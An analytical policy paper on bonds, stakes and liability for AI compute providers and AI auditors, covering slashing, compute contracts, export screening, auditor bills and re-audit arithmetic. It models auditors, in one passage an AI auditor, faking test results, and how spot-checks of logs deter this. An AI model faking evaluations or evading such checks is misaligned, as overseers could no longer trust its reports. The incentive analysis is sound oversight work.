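The calculations for the Open Inference Market assume that auditors do not collude with workers. In BeeNet the operator runs the audits and controls the workers' pay, so workers have to trust it not to invent offences. Lin and Zhang want to hand auditing and payment to independent parties later.

Independent auditors may do no work. *Rationally Analyzing SHELBY* (Crystal, Goren and Kominers, 2025) models storage companies that test one another and earn a small fee for every test they report as passed. If nobody checks the reports, an auditor can skip the test, report a pass and still collect the fee. The companies then have no reason to store anything, since they will pass anyway. The paper proves that the only stable outcome in which each company sticks to one plan is for all of them to store nothing, test nothing and report that everything passed.

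*Shelby* (Goren, Hariri and colleagues, 2025), which describes the design of a storage network of the same name, proves that a few reliable checks can stop auditors from skipping tests. Each successful test leaves the auditor with a short mathematical proof, and the network occasionally requires the auditor to produce one. If a test costs 1 cent and the network asks for one proof in 1,000, a penalty of $10 makes skipping tests unprofitable. The network never confiscates stakes by majority vote, so a dishonest majority can't take an honest member's stake. The result applies to the network's design, and the paper warns that the finished system may differ.

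A second evaluator could spot-check an AI auditor's test logs in the same way, though logs can't show that the auditor chose good tests.

EigenAI relies more on votes. Just over a third of a committee could get an honest operator slashed by falsely reporting that its answer did not match, and two thirds could approve a false answer. Committee members also receive part of any slashed stake, which gives them a financial reason to convict. Employers who could keep a worker's bond would face the same temptation. Alves and colleagues assume that honest operators control at least two thirds of the stake. As a last resort, they suggest that the network's members could agree to split from the dishonest ones and penalise them.

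### Escaping with the stake

Proof of cheating is useless if it arrives after the supplier has withdrawn its stake. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) works out when a network can punish an attacker, without hurting honest members, for making it confirm two conflicting histories.

No network can guarantee that an attacker will lose its stake if messages may be delayed indefinitely and the attacker controls a third of the stake. Suppose the honest members form two equal groups that temporarily cannot reach each other. The attacker tells one group that a payment went to Alice and the other that it went to Bob. Each group hears from two thirds of the network, including the attacker, and confirms the payment it was told about. The attacker then sells its stake before the groups can compare records.

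If honest members may go offline without warning, the network can't punish an attacker who controls half the resources, even when messages arrive promptly. The attacker can stay silent, write its own history and publish it later, and a newcomer can't tell which half was honest. Budish and colleagues show that the network can punish only the attacker if honest members stay online, messages arrive within a known time and the attacker holds less than two thirds of the stake.

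That result helps explain why Ethereum makes validators wait before withdrawing. For AI services, the wait would have to be long enough for someone to discover a failure. A week may be enough to re-run a job on a graphics card, but a flaw that a safety audit missed might take three years to appear. An auditor that could otherwise earn 8 percent a year would give up about $260,000 in returns by locking up $1 million for that long.

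The stake's value may also change during the wait. If the token's price fell by 80 percent, a stake worth $1 million would be worth $200,000, while the gain from cheating might stay the same. The network could demand more tokens as the price fell, but a supplier that was short of money might leave instead.

The prospect of a fall in the token's price may be a weak deterrent to attacks, even though an attacker's own tokens would lose value too. Budish and colleagues find little evidence that such attacks cause lasting falls, and any fall would hurt honest holders just as much. The prospect of a fall also does little to prevent bribery. If 1,000 suppliers each hold $100,000 of tokens, each may reason that its own vote will not decide whether the price collapses, and accept $1,000 to help an attacker. If the network would slash each supplier that helped, each bribe would have to exceed $100,000.

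An attacker can even profit from the collapse. Suppose it has a $1 million stake and has placed bets that will pay $5 million if the network's token halves in price. It makes the network confirm false records, the price halves, and the network confiscates the stake. The attacker comes out $4 million ahead. The bets might go undetected, since the attacker could have placed them on an exchange in another country.

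Outside profits can far exceed a stake, as the one deliberate offence in eth2book's account of Ethereum shows. In April 2023 a validator exploited a relay, a service that passes blocks of transactions to validators. US prosecutors allege that two brothers used the exploit to take about $25 million from automated traders in 12 seconds. A full stake of 32 ETH was worth about $60,000 at the time, so confiscating all of it would have offset little of the alleged gain. Prosecutors could threaten more than the loss of a stake because they believed they knew who was behind the validator. The brothers denied the charges, and their first trial ended without a verdict in November 2025.

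### Ways to strengthen a stake

A network could demand larger stakes, but they would cost more. *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain* (Gans and Gandal, 2019) finds that a sustainable network costs the same to run whether its members spend money on computing or lock up capital. At 5 percent, locking up $100 million costs $5 million a year, which customers presumably pay in the end. A person with one graphics card could not join on those terms. A larger stake would also mean that a bribe had to be larger to work, but it would not rule out bribery.

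Delayed payment costs newcomers less and suits suppliers who do many small jobs, but it works poorly for auditors. An auditor earning $200,000 a year from two audits would have to go unpaid for years before it had much to lose, and it would still need to pay its staff.

Networks can also try to make cheating harder through hardware attestation, in which some processors can sign a statement that they ran a particular program in a protected area. A customer could then ask for proof that the provider had loaded the advertised model, without paying someone to run it again. EigenAI uses such hardware to keep customers' questions secret while the committee checks an answer. But as Shang and colleagues point out, this transfers trust to the hardware. An owner who can open the machine may be able to extract its secret keys, and would have more reason to try if the machine handled valuable data. Attestation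 also can't show that an auditor exercised good judgment.

A network could also let suppliers keep their names secret but give each person only one account. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that online misbehaviour usually goes unpunished because people can discard their identities, rather than because they are anonymous. They propose enforcing the one-account limit by handing out accounts at gatherings that people attend in person. The network could then exclude a cheat for good without knowing the cheat's name. It still couldn't claim the cheat's savings, and a company could pay a thousand people to attend and then use their accounts.

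A network that needs more protection can admit only suppliers that give their legal names. It can then compare their stakes with their financial accounts and sue for any loss above the stake. Kraken is a licensed business with customers who can leave, so it has more to lose than the ETH behind any one of its keys. For a compute provider in a similar position, the customer agreement may matter more than the stake.

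## What compute contracts now provide

The biggest buyers of computing for AI deal with named companies and rely on long written contracts. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out processors for AI work, has filed two of these contracts with the US securities regulator, with the parts it treats as confidential removed. Its Dutch rival Nebius has described a third. The published terms include refunds, termination rights and, in one case, liquidated damages, but no performance bond.

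### CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, sets the general terms for every order OpenAI places. By September 2025 those orders came to as much as $22.4 billion. The public copy omits the order forms, which contain the prices and technical specifications. It also omits the exhibit on service levels, so an outsider can't tell how much downtime CoreWeave is allowed or what it owes for exceeding it.

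The main text of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI contains some firm duties. CoreWeave must work to the standard of experts in its field, and needs OpenAI's written consent to change a technical specification. It can replace equipment with similar equipment only if the change causes no delay and does not reduce performance. OpenAI could probably detect most breaches of these duties itself, because it rents "bare metal", whole machines that it controls directly.

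If an event beyond CoreWeave's control prevents it from providing service, OpenAI does not pay for that service. If the event lasts 30 consecutive days, OpenAI can cancel the affected order and get back any unused prepaid fees.

OpenAI bears most larger losses itself. Neither company owes the other for lost revenue or indirect losses, so if a careless engineer at CoreWeave took ChatGPT offline for a day, OpenAI generally couldn't claim the sales it lost. The contract also caps each company's total liability and sets a separate cap for security failures, but CoreWeave removed both amounts from the public copy. Neither the caps nor the exclusion of lost revenue applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

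A provider that deliberately rented OpenAI's processors to a higher bidder might still keep this protection. New York law governs the contract, and New York's highest court read a similar exception narrowly in *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994). A software supplier had abandoned an unprofitable job, and the court held that "willful acts" did not cover a breach motivated by the supplier's own financial interest. OpenAI's contract is worded differently, so a court could decide otherwise.

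OpenAI also can't deduct what CoreWeave owes it from its payments to CoreWeave, which would be the easiest way to collect agreed damages. An order form could allow this, because order forms take priority over the main text. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to pay in full and then claim its money from CoreWeave, which might be insolvent by then. A bond would protect OpenAI against that risk.

Either OpenAI or CoreWeave can terminate the contract over a serious breach that the other doesn't fix within a set number of days, which is redacted. Much of the contract deals with the risk that OpenAI might stop paying. OpenAI has to warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay its fees within the next four months. If CoreWeave terminates, it has to try to resell the capacity and deduct the proceeds from what OpenAI owes.

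Neither OpenAI nor CoreWeave is pseudonymous. Each warrants that it has identified itself accurately and is not insolvent, and both chief executives signed. But OpenAI vouches for information about its users only as far as it knows, and CoreWeave vouches for information about its subcontractors with the same limit.

### CoreWeave's contract with Meta

Meta's terms are less favourable to the customer. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta dates from December 2023 and was still in use in April 2026 (CoreWeave, 2026).

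The "Bulk Credits" in the contract are computing time that Meta has paid for in advance, not compensation. CoreWeave can suspend the service for emergency maintenance whenever it sees fit, and it owes no damages for interruptions due to maintenance or events beyond its control. It promises that the service will broadly match its published documentation, but if the service doesn't, Meta's only remedies are to terminate the contract and get back its unused prepayments.

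The published text gives Meta no payment for late delivery. It also excludes claims for business interruption and "cover", the extra cost of buying a replacement elsewhere. That extra cost is most of what a surety pays when a builder defaults. A surety can generally rely on the same exclusions as the supplier, so an ordinary bond would add little to this contract. Meta would have to negotiate away the exclusion of cover first, or get a bond that expressly covered replacement costs.

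If CoreWeave terminates because of Meta's breach, Meta owes all the remaining fees, less whatever CoreWeave earns by reselling the capacity. CoreWeave is therefore much better protected against loss than Meta is. Meta's order forms take priority here too and may contain better terms, but they are also unpublished.

### Microsoft's advance payments to Nebius

In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to rent processors for five years at a new Nebius data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. Nebius's notice to investors, *Commercial Agreement with Microsoft* (2025), lists "liquidated damages for late delivery" among the contract's customary provisions but doesn't give the rate.

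Nebius is delivering the processors in nine batches, or tranches. If a tranche is still late after a grace period, Microsoft can cancel it unless Nebius provides other capacity. This suits computing much better than the A312 construction bond's requirement to terminate the whole contract. Nebius can arrange a substitute instead of losing the business, a choice much like a surety's.

The two companies' duties began only once Nebius confirmed that it had the financing it needed, much of which comes from Microsoft. Microsoft committed to pay up to $17.39 billion, including about $6.96 billion (40 percent) upfront, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026), which draws on Nebius's annual report of 30 April 2026.

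Microsoft does not seem to have paid the $6.96 billion at signing. The payments depend on Nebius deploying the processors and making them available, so Microsoft should lose little or no prepaid money if a tranche never arrives. Nebius delivered the first tranche in November 2025 and the second in February 2026. At the end of 2025, it held about $1.58 billion in customer prepayments for services it had yet to provide, not necessarily all from Microsoft.

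The greater danger comes after delivery. Suppose the nine tranches are equal and Microsoft pays $773 million upfront for one of them. If Nebius uses up the prepayment evenly over five years but goes bankrupt after one, Microsoft has paid about $619 million for computing it has not received. It might recover little of this, because Nebius planned to borrow against the contract and secured lenders normally get paid first. Microsoft has also agreed not to terminate the contract just because Nebius has entered US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, if Nebius is using it to reorganise or to transfer the contract.

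A US agency may require a bond for services on several grounds, including large advance payments. If Microsoft had paid the full $6.96 billion before using any of the compute, a single surety would have needed almost $70 billion in capital and surplus to cover that payment under the rules for federal bonds.

Such prepayments are becoming an important source of funding for the industry. Nebius (2026) told investors that "substantial customer prepayment terms" had strengthened its funding in the second quarter. If a customer asked for a bond, the surety might therefore have to guarantee money that the provider had already spent on processors.

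The Energy Mag reports that Microsoft can receive service credits or terminate individual tranches for outages and some delays. A service credit is a discount agreed in advance. Suppose a customer pays $10 million a month under a contract that promises 99.5 percent uptime, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. If the machines fail for 36 hours and the contract sets a 10 percent credit for an outage of that length, the customer gets $1 million off a later bill, twice the $500,000 it paid for the lost hours.

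A credit is easy to administer because both sides can usually see when the machines stopped. But it is typically worth no more than the month's bill, however much the outage cost the customer, and it is worth very little if the provider has gone bankrupt. A customer that has already paid for the next year has no bill to reduce, so it would need a refund or extra time on the machines.

The published terms of the three contracts compare as follows:

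| | CoreWeave and OpenAI | CoreWeave and Meta | Nebius and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | No specific remedy in the published text | No specific remedy in the published text | Liquidated damages, and cancellation of late tranches |
| Downtime | Unpublished exhibit | Unpublished exhibit | Service credits, and cancellation of tranches |
| Excluded losses | Lost revenue and indirect losses | The same, plus lost profits, replacement costs and business interruption | Unpublished |
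| Cap on liability | Redacted | Redacted | Unpublished |

### Who Google's guarantees protect

Some compute companies have a rich guarantor. Fluidstack, which builds and runs AI clusters, rents data-centre space from former bitcoin miners. In August 2025 it signed ten-year leases worth about $6.7 billion in total with one of them, TeraWulf. TeraWulf had to borrow to prepare the buildings, and lenders would have been wary of a loan that depended on rent from a young company. Google therefore agreed to cover up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations under the leases. In return, Google got the right to buy shares that would bring its stake in TeraWulf to about 14 percent. A month later, Google guaranteed $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to another miner, Cipher Mining, on similar terms.

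This arrangement is close to a surety bond. Fluidstack owes the rent, the landlord is the beneficiary and Google is the surety, though Google's fee was the right to buy shares in the landlord. The landlord's lenders benefit too, because the rent repays their loans.

Fluidstack's own customers are not beneficiaries. Suppose a start-up prepays Fluidstack for processors and Fluidstack delivers none. As long as Fluidstack pays its rent, Google owes nobody anything under the guarantee. If Fluidstack collapses, Google may owe the landlord several years of rent, while the start-up has to claim its prepayment in the bankruptcy. (It may benefit indirectly, since a landlord with a guaranteed income is less likely to fail and close the building.)

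The guarantees show that a third party will back a young compute company with billions of dollars if it knows the company and has enough to gain. They cover rent, which is unusually easy to check because the tenant has either paid or not. A guarantor would probably be more reluctant to guarantee delivery of a working cluster, since it would bear the risk of late chips and unfinished power lines.

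### The price of a late cluster

The calculation used for the start-up's 200 late processors gives much larger sums for a big cluster. Suppose a company rents 10,000 processors at $2.50 an hour each for five years. If they are late, it can rent substitutes at $3.25, or $0.75 more:

10,000 × 24 × $0.75 = $180,000 a day

A delay of 90 days would cost

90 × $180,000 = $16.2 million

An American court would probably enforce this rate. The rate would also remove the provider's most obvious reason to deliver late on purpose, because if the provider rented the same processors to someone else at $3.25, it would earn an extra $180,000 a day and owe all of it to the customer. The customer would almost certainly notice that 10,000 processors were missing, so the damages don't need to be higher to offset a low chance of detection.

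A fixed rate works less well if prices move after the companies sign. If substitutes rose to $4 an hour, the provider could gain $360,000 a day by renting the processors to someone else and pay only $180,000 in damages. The damages would leave $180,000 of the customer's daily loss uncovered. The contract could instead set the daily rate at the difference between the contract price and a published rental price. Damages would then follow the real loss more closely and fall to zero if substitutes became cheaper than the contract.

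Other terms can reduce the payment a good deal. A 30-day grace period, for example, would cut it from $16.2 million to $10.8 million.

A provider that could get a $16.2 million bond could afford it. At the construction industry's usual 1 to 3 percent, the bond would cost between $162,000 and $486,000, compared with the customer's rent of $219 million a year. But if the customer had prepaid 40 percent of the five-year price, as Microsoft agreed to do, the bond would cover less than 4 percent of the $438 million prepayment. Buyers may well care more about recovering their prepayments than about damages for delay, and paying only as each tranche starts working costs less than a $438 million bond.

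### A delay settled by rescheduling

In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion because an outside developer was late with a data centre. The affected customer had agreed to later delivery dates and a longer contract, so CoreWeave still expected to earn the full original price. It is not public whether CoreWeave also paid damages.

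The Wall Street Journal later reported that the site was in Denton, Texas, that the cluster was for OpenAI, and that rain and wind had delayed the concrete work by about 60 days. OpenAI's contract excuses delays from natural events only if CoreWeave could not reasonably work around them, and it makes CoreWeave responsible for its subcontractors. The companies could have spent years arguing over whether rain in Texas was foreseeable and whether the developer counted as a subcontractor.

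Rescheduling was presumably cheaper than that argument, and OpenAI still needed the processors. The Italian officials seem to have done something similar with late public works, although a large company can afford a lawsuit more easily than a small town can.

An extension is not free for the customer, though. Suppose the 10,000 processors arrive 90 days late and the provider adds 90 days to the end of the contract. The customer gets the same number of hours for the same price, but some of them come five years later, when the processors are old. If similar machines then rent for $1 an hour, the customer will be overpaying by $1.50:

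10,000 × 24 × 90 × $1.50 = $32.4 million

That is twice the $16.2 million in damages, before discounting for the years in between. A customer that agreed to an extension could ask for a lower price at the end.

In the best-known lawsuit that followed, shareholders sued CoreWeave in January 2026, alleging that it had overstated its ability to meet demand and understated its dependence on a single data-centre supplier. No customer seems to have sued over the delay. A surety would learn very little about how to price a bond from such a quiet settlement.

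### Screening customers

A customer will complain if it receives 8,000 processors instead of 10,000, but usually not if the provider fails to check its identity, and certainly not if the customer lied about it. The provider also loses revenue whenever it turns a customer away.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes this urgent for many providers. The US export-control agency, BIS (2026), says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping advanced chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another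 country under a US arms embargo.

Computing counts as "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier example would total about 13 times the threshold if they were H100s. Chips split between two sites still count together if the sites share work as a unified whole.

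The rule also applies when a data centre changes what it does with its chips. Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, then a year later rents 1,000 of them to a firm with a Chinese parent. The company would need a licence for the rental, even if it had bought the chips second-hand. Providers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

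To prove a violation, officials have to show what the provider knew. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look. But a customer in Singapore with local directors and a hidden Chinese owner could still fool a careful provider. Most of the evidence would be in the provider's files or the customer's bank records. Officials might learn of the case from a former employee or an intelligence agency, perhaps years later.

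Private contracts can make detection harder. Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave can look at OpenAI's data only where the law requires it, and can collect only statistics about the performance of its own service. If OpenAI or its users use the machines to break the law, CoreWeave's sole remedy is to have OpenAI cover any resulting claims. It can't terminate the contract for that reason, although it can suspend the service if a court or regulator orders it to. These terms make sense for a customer with valuable secrets, but they leave the provider little ability to police how the customer uses the machines.

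### What a screening bond would add

The customer would be a poor beneficiary of a bond for screening, because it may be the one hiding something. The bond would have to be payable to the government, which already has stronger tools. The government can fine a company about $375,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more, and can bar it from buying advanced American chips. A large provider constantly needs new processors, so such a ban would threaten it far more than losing a bond.

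Suppose a provider can earn an extra $0.50 an hour by renting 1,000 H100s to a forbidden customer. Over a year it gains

1,000 × 8,760 × $0.50 = $4.38 million

If the provider has a 10 percent chance of being caught, and officials never accuse honest providers, it must stand to lose at least $43.8 million to be deterred. At a total rent of $3 an hour, the year's rent would be about $26.3 million. A fine of twice the year's rent, $52.6 million, would be enough to deter the provider without any bond.

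The fine fails if the provider can't pay it. A small foreign company with $5 million that American officials can reach would expect to lose only $500,000 on average, and would still come out well ahead. A $52.6 million bond would guarantee that the government got paid, but the company could hardly provide security for that much, so a surety would probably refuse to issue it. That might be useful, since it would keep the company out of the market, but the licensing agency could do the same by rejecting weak applicants. (A market of anonymous workers would have no company for either of them to assess.)

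A surety would also struggle to price the risk. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals are open to dispute, and the agency is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. A surety that issued a bond now could face claims under rules that change next year.

US import bonds are a more promising model, because they combine a surety with liquidated damages and secure a duty to the public, with the government as beneficiary. If customs officials order an importer to return goods to their custody and it doesn't, the importer and its surety owe an agreed sum. For restricted or prohibited goods, this is generally three times the goods' value. Officials don't have to prove that the goods hurt anyone, and they can easily tell whether the goods came back.

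Some screening duties are similarly easy to check. According to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's guide to a separate export policy, exporters must give the agency a description of the buyer's procedures for checking customers and a list of any intended remote users in certain countries, including China. A bond could secure a provider's duties to deliver such a list by a set date, keep ownership documents for each large customer, and disconnect a customer within, say, 24 hours of an official order. The sum for each duty could be modest, and a surety could judge fairly well whether a provider had the staff and systems to comply.

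The bond would add most for providers with few assets in the United States, because officials would otherwise have trouble collecting a fine from them. It would not show whether the ownership documents were genuine, so a provider could file every list on time and still unknowingly rent 1,000 processors to a front company with convincing papers.

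## What laws and proposals ask of AI auditors

Compute contracts set a payment for some failures, such as late delivery, but American bills on AI auditors mostly do not. Three of these bills describe an auditor's duties in some detail, but none of the three would require the auditor to post a bond or buy insurance. One would protect auditors from most lawsuits after a disaster. The European Union requires some certifiers of AI systems to carry insurance, but that insurance may not cover people harmed by an unsafe system.

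### American bills and laws

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest AI developers to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the auditor would report to the government and the developer at the same time on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. It would also keep its records for five years. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

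Under the bill, people could sue a licensed auditor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed only for death or serious injury caused by the auditor's wilful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and they could not demand the auditor's documents until the court had resolved any motion to dismiss. If an auditor knowingly approved a model it had never tested, and the model carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property but injured nobody, the property owners could not recover anything from the auditor. The sponsors' summary, Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), does not mention this immunity.

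An ordinary performance bond would probably not help those owners, because a surety can usually raise the same defences as the supplier. A fixed sum forfeited to the government might still be owed despite the immunity, since it would not be a claim for loss, but Congress would have to write it into the law.

An auditor's main risk under the FRONTIER Act is losing its licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if the auditor failed to meet its obligations. Read literally, this could apply to an auditor that sent one report a day late. The bill sets fines for developers that break the auditing rules but none for auditors. Agreed damages could provide a smaller penalty, since an official who would hesitate to revoke a licence over one late report might be willing to charge the auditor $5,000.

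New York State Senate's *S. 10373*, a bill from May 2026, would similarly require large developers to hire a verifier every year and forbid them from making the verifier's pay depend on the results. From 2029 they could use only state-accredited verifiers. A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, while a verifier could lose its accreditation. The state office could also set any requirements it thought reasonably necessary for the quality and independence of the work. That power might let it require a bond, although the bill does not mention one.

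California's *Assembly Bill No. 1405* (2025), as introduced, would make AI auditors register with the state before carrying out any audit required by state law. An auditor could not hold a financial interest in the company it audited beyond what the audit required, or take a job there within 12 months of finishing the audit. It would have to give the state a name, a phone number, an email address and, if it had one, a street address. The state would not learn what the auditor owned, so registration would do little to show whether the auditor could pay for a mistake.

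*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first American state law to require a yearly independent audit of large AI developers. Audits begin in 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A member of the public who relied on a bad audit could not sue under the law. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules of this kind.

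Other states have offered developers legal protection in return for passing an audit. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a 2026 essay by the law professor Gabriel Weil, describes two such schemes. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which up to five approved organisations can issue certificates that help a developer in court without protecting it completely. A carelessly issued certificate could then do extra damage by making it harder for victims to recover money from the developer.

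### Insurance for European certifiers

The EU's AI Act relies on "notified bodies", organisations that governments approve to certify some high-risk AI systems. Each must carry appropriate liability insurance unless its government accepts the liability or does the work itself (Langenbucher 2026, *AI Gatekeepers*). Few developers will have to use a notified body, because the Act lets most check their own systems. The main exception is for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when official technical standards do not exist or the developer has not fully applied them.

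It is unclear who could claim on this insurance. Langenbucher thinks it more likely covers a notified body's liability to its client than its liability to people harmed by a system it certified. The Act gives those people no right to damages, so they would have to rely on national law.

National courts can disagree about the same certifier. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had certified breast implants from the French manufacturer PIP, which used industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test individual implants or read the manufacturer's business records, and it left liability to national law. Germany's highest civil court found that TÜV had met its obligations, while French courts found it negligent.

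The scandal led EU lawmakers to require unannounced visits. Proving that a certifier made such a visit is much easier than proving that it took adequate care, because the visit either happened or did not. A bond could secure a similar duty for an AI auditor, such as testing the deployed model on five days that the developer does not know in advance.

### Standards and evaluator agreements

Brundage and colleagues would regulate auditors mostly through accreditation. They recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They also want waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and standard terms to stop developers from seeking out lenient auditors. None of their eight recommendations would require auditors to post a bond or carry insurance.

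They do recommend some legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, provided the protection leaves no gap in liability. The FRONTIER Act's immunity is broader, covering an auditor that held a licence at the time of the assessment even if it was careless.

Brundage and colleagues also sort audits into four levels by how much confidence they can provide. They recommend the first level as a starting point for advanced AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the fourth. A bond for a first-level audit should therefore not pay out merely because the developer lied, since the auditor did not promise to detect every lie.

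Current agreements with evaluators give developers some control over what the public learns. Anthropic's October update on its evaluators says that six METR staff have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information from its assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. If such an agreement included a daily charge for lateness, the charge should not apply to delays the developer requested.

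### Who else could put up the money

Courts have been wary of making auditors pay everyone who relies on their work. In *Ultramares* (1931), New York's highest court warned that accountants could face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". An auditor of a popular AI model could have the same problem on a larger scale. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a regulator for company auditors and barred them from selling some consulting services to their audit clients but, as Langenbucher notes, did not fundamentally change their liability.

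American law professors Frank Partnoy and John Coffee each proposed making financial auditors pay when a client's accounts turned out to be false, even without proof that the auditor had been careless. Under Partnoy's plan, the auditor would owe an agreed percentage of the client's liability, subject to a legal minimum. Coffee would cap the payment at a multiple of the auditor's yearly fees from that client.

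Suppose an auditor earns $2 million from a client that owes investors $500 million for false accounts. The auditor would pay $25 million if it owed 5 percent of the client's liability, or $20 million under Coffee's cap of ten times its fees. If the client instead owed $10 billion, the auditor would pay $500 million under the percentage rule but still $20 million under the cap. A surety could work with Coffee's cap because it would know its maximum loss when it issued the bond.

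Langenbucher argues that this kind of strict liability suits AI auditors even less than financial auditors. AI laws use terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" that have no settled meaning, so an auditor could have to pay for an honest disagreement about what they mean, and might recommend excessive precautions to avoid this. If it could not tell honest clients from dishonest ones, it would also have to charge all of them for the average risk, which might drive some honest clients away.

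An insurer could bear the risk instead. In 2002 Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed "financial statement insurance", which would cover investors' losses from false accounts. The insurer would choose and pay the auditor. The company would publish its premium and the amount of coverage, so investors could see how risky the insurer thought the accounts were.

Weil recommends compulsory liability insurance for AI developers. He objects to the American bills because developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors, who would then have a reason to be lenient. An insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money, but only up to the policy's limit. With a limit of $1 billion, it would have no financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $1 billion or $50 billion.

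Another proposal would raise the money from investors through "AI risk bonds". Unlike a surety's bond, these are loans, and they work like the catastrophe bonds that insurers sell to cover hurricanes. The developer defines a harmful event in advance, and investors put money into escrow. If the event happens, the money goes to the victims. Otherwise, the investors get it back with interest.

The interest rate depends on how likely investors think the event is. Suppose a safe investment pays 4 percent a year, and investors believe there is a 2 percent chance that they will lose everything. If they care only about their average return, they need

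1.04 ÷ 0.98 − 1 ≈ 6.1 percent

If a favourable audit convinces them that the chance is only 1 percent, they need about 5.1 percent. On a $100 million bond, the audit would save the developer about $1.1 million a year.

A developer would therefore have good reason to seek a generous auditor. The proposal suggests assigning auditors in rotation from an approved pool and banning fees that depend on the result. It does not require auditors to put up any money. The $100 million belongs to the investors, so the developer would not lose it, and its incentive to be careful would come mainly from the interest rate.

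The arrangements differ in whose money is at risk and what releases it:

| Arrangement | Who puts up the money | Who can claim | On what event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance for EU notified bodies | The notified body's insurer | Probably its client, and outsiders only where national law allows | The notified body is liable for a faulty assessment |
| Capped strict liability | The auditor | Investors | The client's accounts are false |
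| Financial statement insurance | The client's insurer | Investors | False accounts cause a loss |
| Compulsory insurance for developers | The developer's insurer | People the developer harms | The developer is legally liable |
| AI risk bond | Investors | Victims | The event defined in the bond |
| Performance bond for an audit | A surety, which then recovers from the auditor | Whoever the bond names | The auditor breaks a specified duty |

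Only two of these, capped strict liability and the performance bond, put the auditor's own money at risk. Insurance for notified bodies might also do so indirectly, if careless bodies then had to pay higher premiums.

### Duties that an outsider can check

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor's licence application would include a plan describing its tests and methods. A third party could later compare this plan with the auditor's logs and check report dates, stored records and financial ties. The third party would still miss some failures, because an auditor can hide shares in a relative's name or invent a log entry.

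The auditor would have 72 hours to tell the government about an imminent catastrophic risk, but the clock would start only when the auditor decided that such a risk existed. An auditor that did not want to upset its client could postpone that decision. A duty to report any model that failed a particular test would be easier to enforce, though it would produce some false alarms.

The auditor's central task under the bill is to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose two auditors agree that a model will bring $10 billion of benefits and that a disaster would cost $1 trillion. One puts the chance of disaster at 0.5 percent, for an expected loss of $5 billion, and approves the model. The other puts it at 2 percent, for an expected loss of $20 billion, and does not approve it. Both may have run every test properly and read the evidence carefully.

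If the first auditor's bond paid out whenever an approved model caused harm, the auditor would in effect be insuring the model. A bond can sensibly guarantee that the auditor ran the tests, recorded the results and explained its estimate, but it should not guarantee that the estimate was right.

### A bond for one audit

Suppose an auditor charges $2 million and could save $600,000 by skipping difficult tests and inventing the results. A second evaluator later re-audits the work by checking the logs and repeating some of the tests. The re-audit fails 15 percent of auditors who cheated and 1 percent of those who were honest. For cheating not to pay, an auditor that fails must lose at least

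$600,000 ÷ (0.15 − 0.01) ≈ $4.3 million

This is more than twice the fee. An honest auditor would lose about $43,000 per audit on average through false accusations. If the auditor deposited $4.3 million of its own money and could otherwise earn 8 percent on it, the deposit would also cost about $343,000 a year. A surety bond at 3 percent would cost about $129,000 a year, but the surety would want to know that the auditor could repay the surety.

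Many small auditors could not repay the surety in full. If the surety could recover only $500,000 from the auditor, skipping the tests would raise the auditor's average loss by 14 percent of that amount, or $70,000. The auditor would still be $530,000 better off on average.

A better re-audit would help more than a larger bond. If it caught 31 percent of cheats and still failed only 1 percent of honest auditors, a $2 million bond would be enough. The developer could then pay the whole fee into escrow, to be released once the auditor passed the re-audit. Most auditors would need a loan to pay their staff in the meantime.

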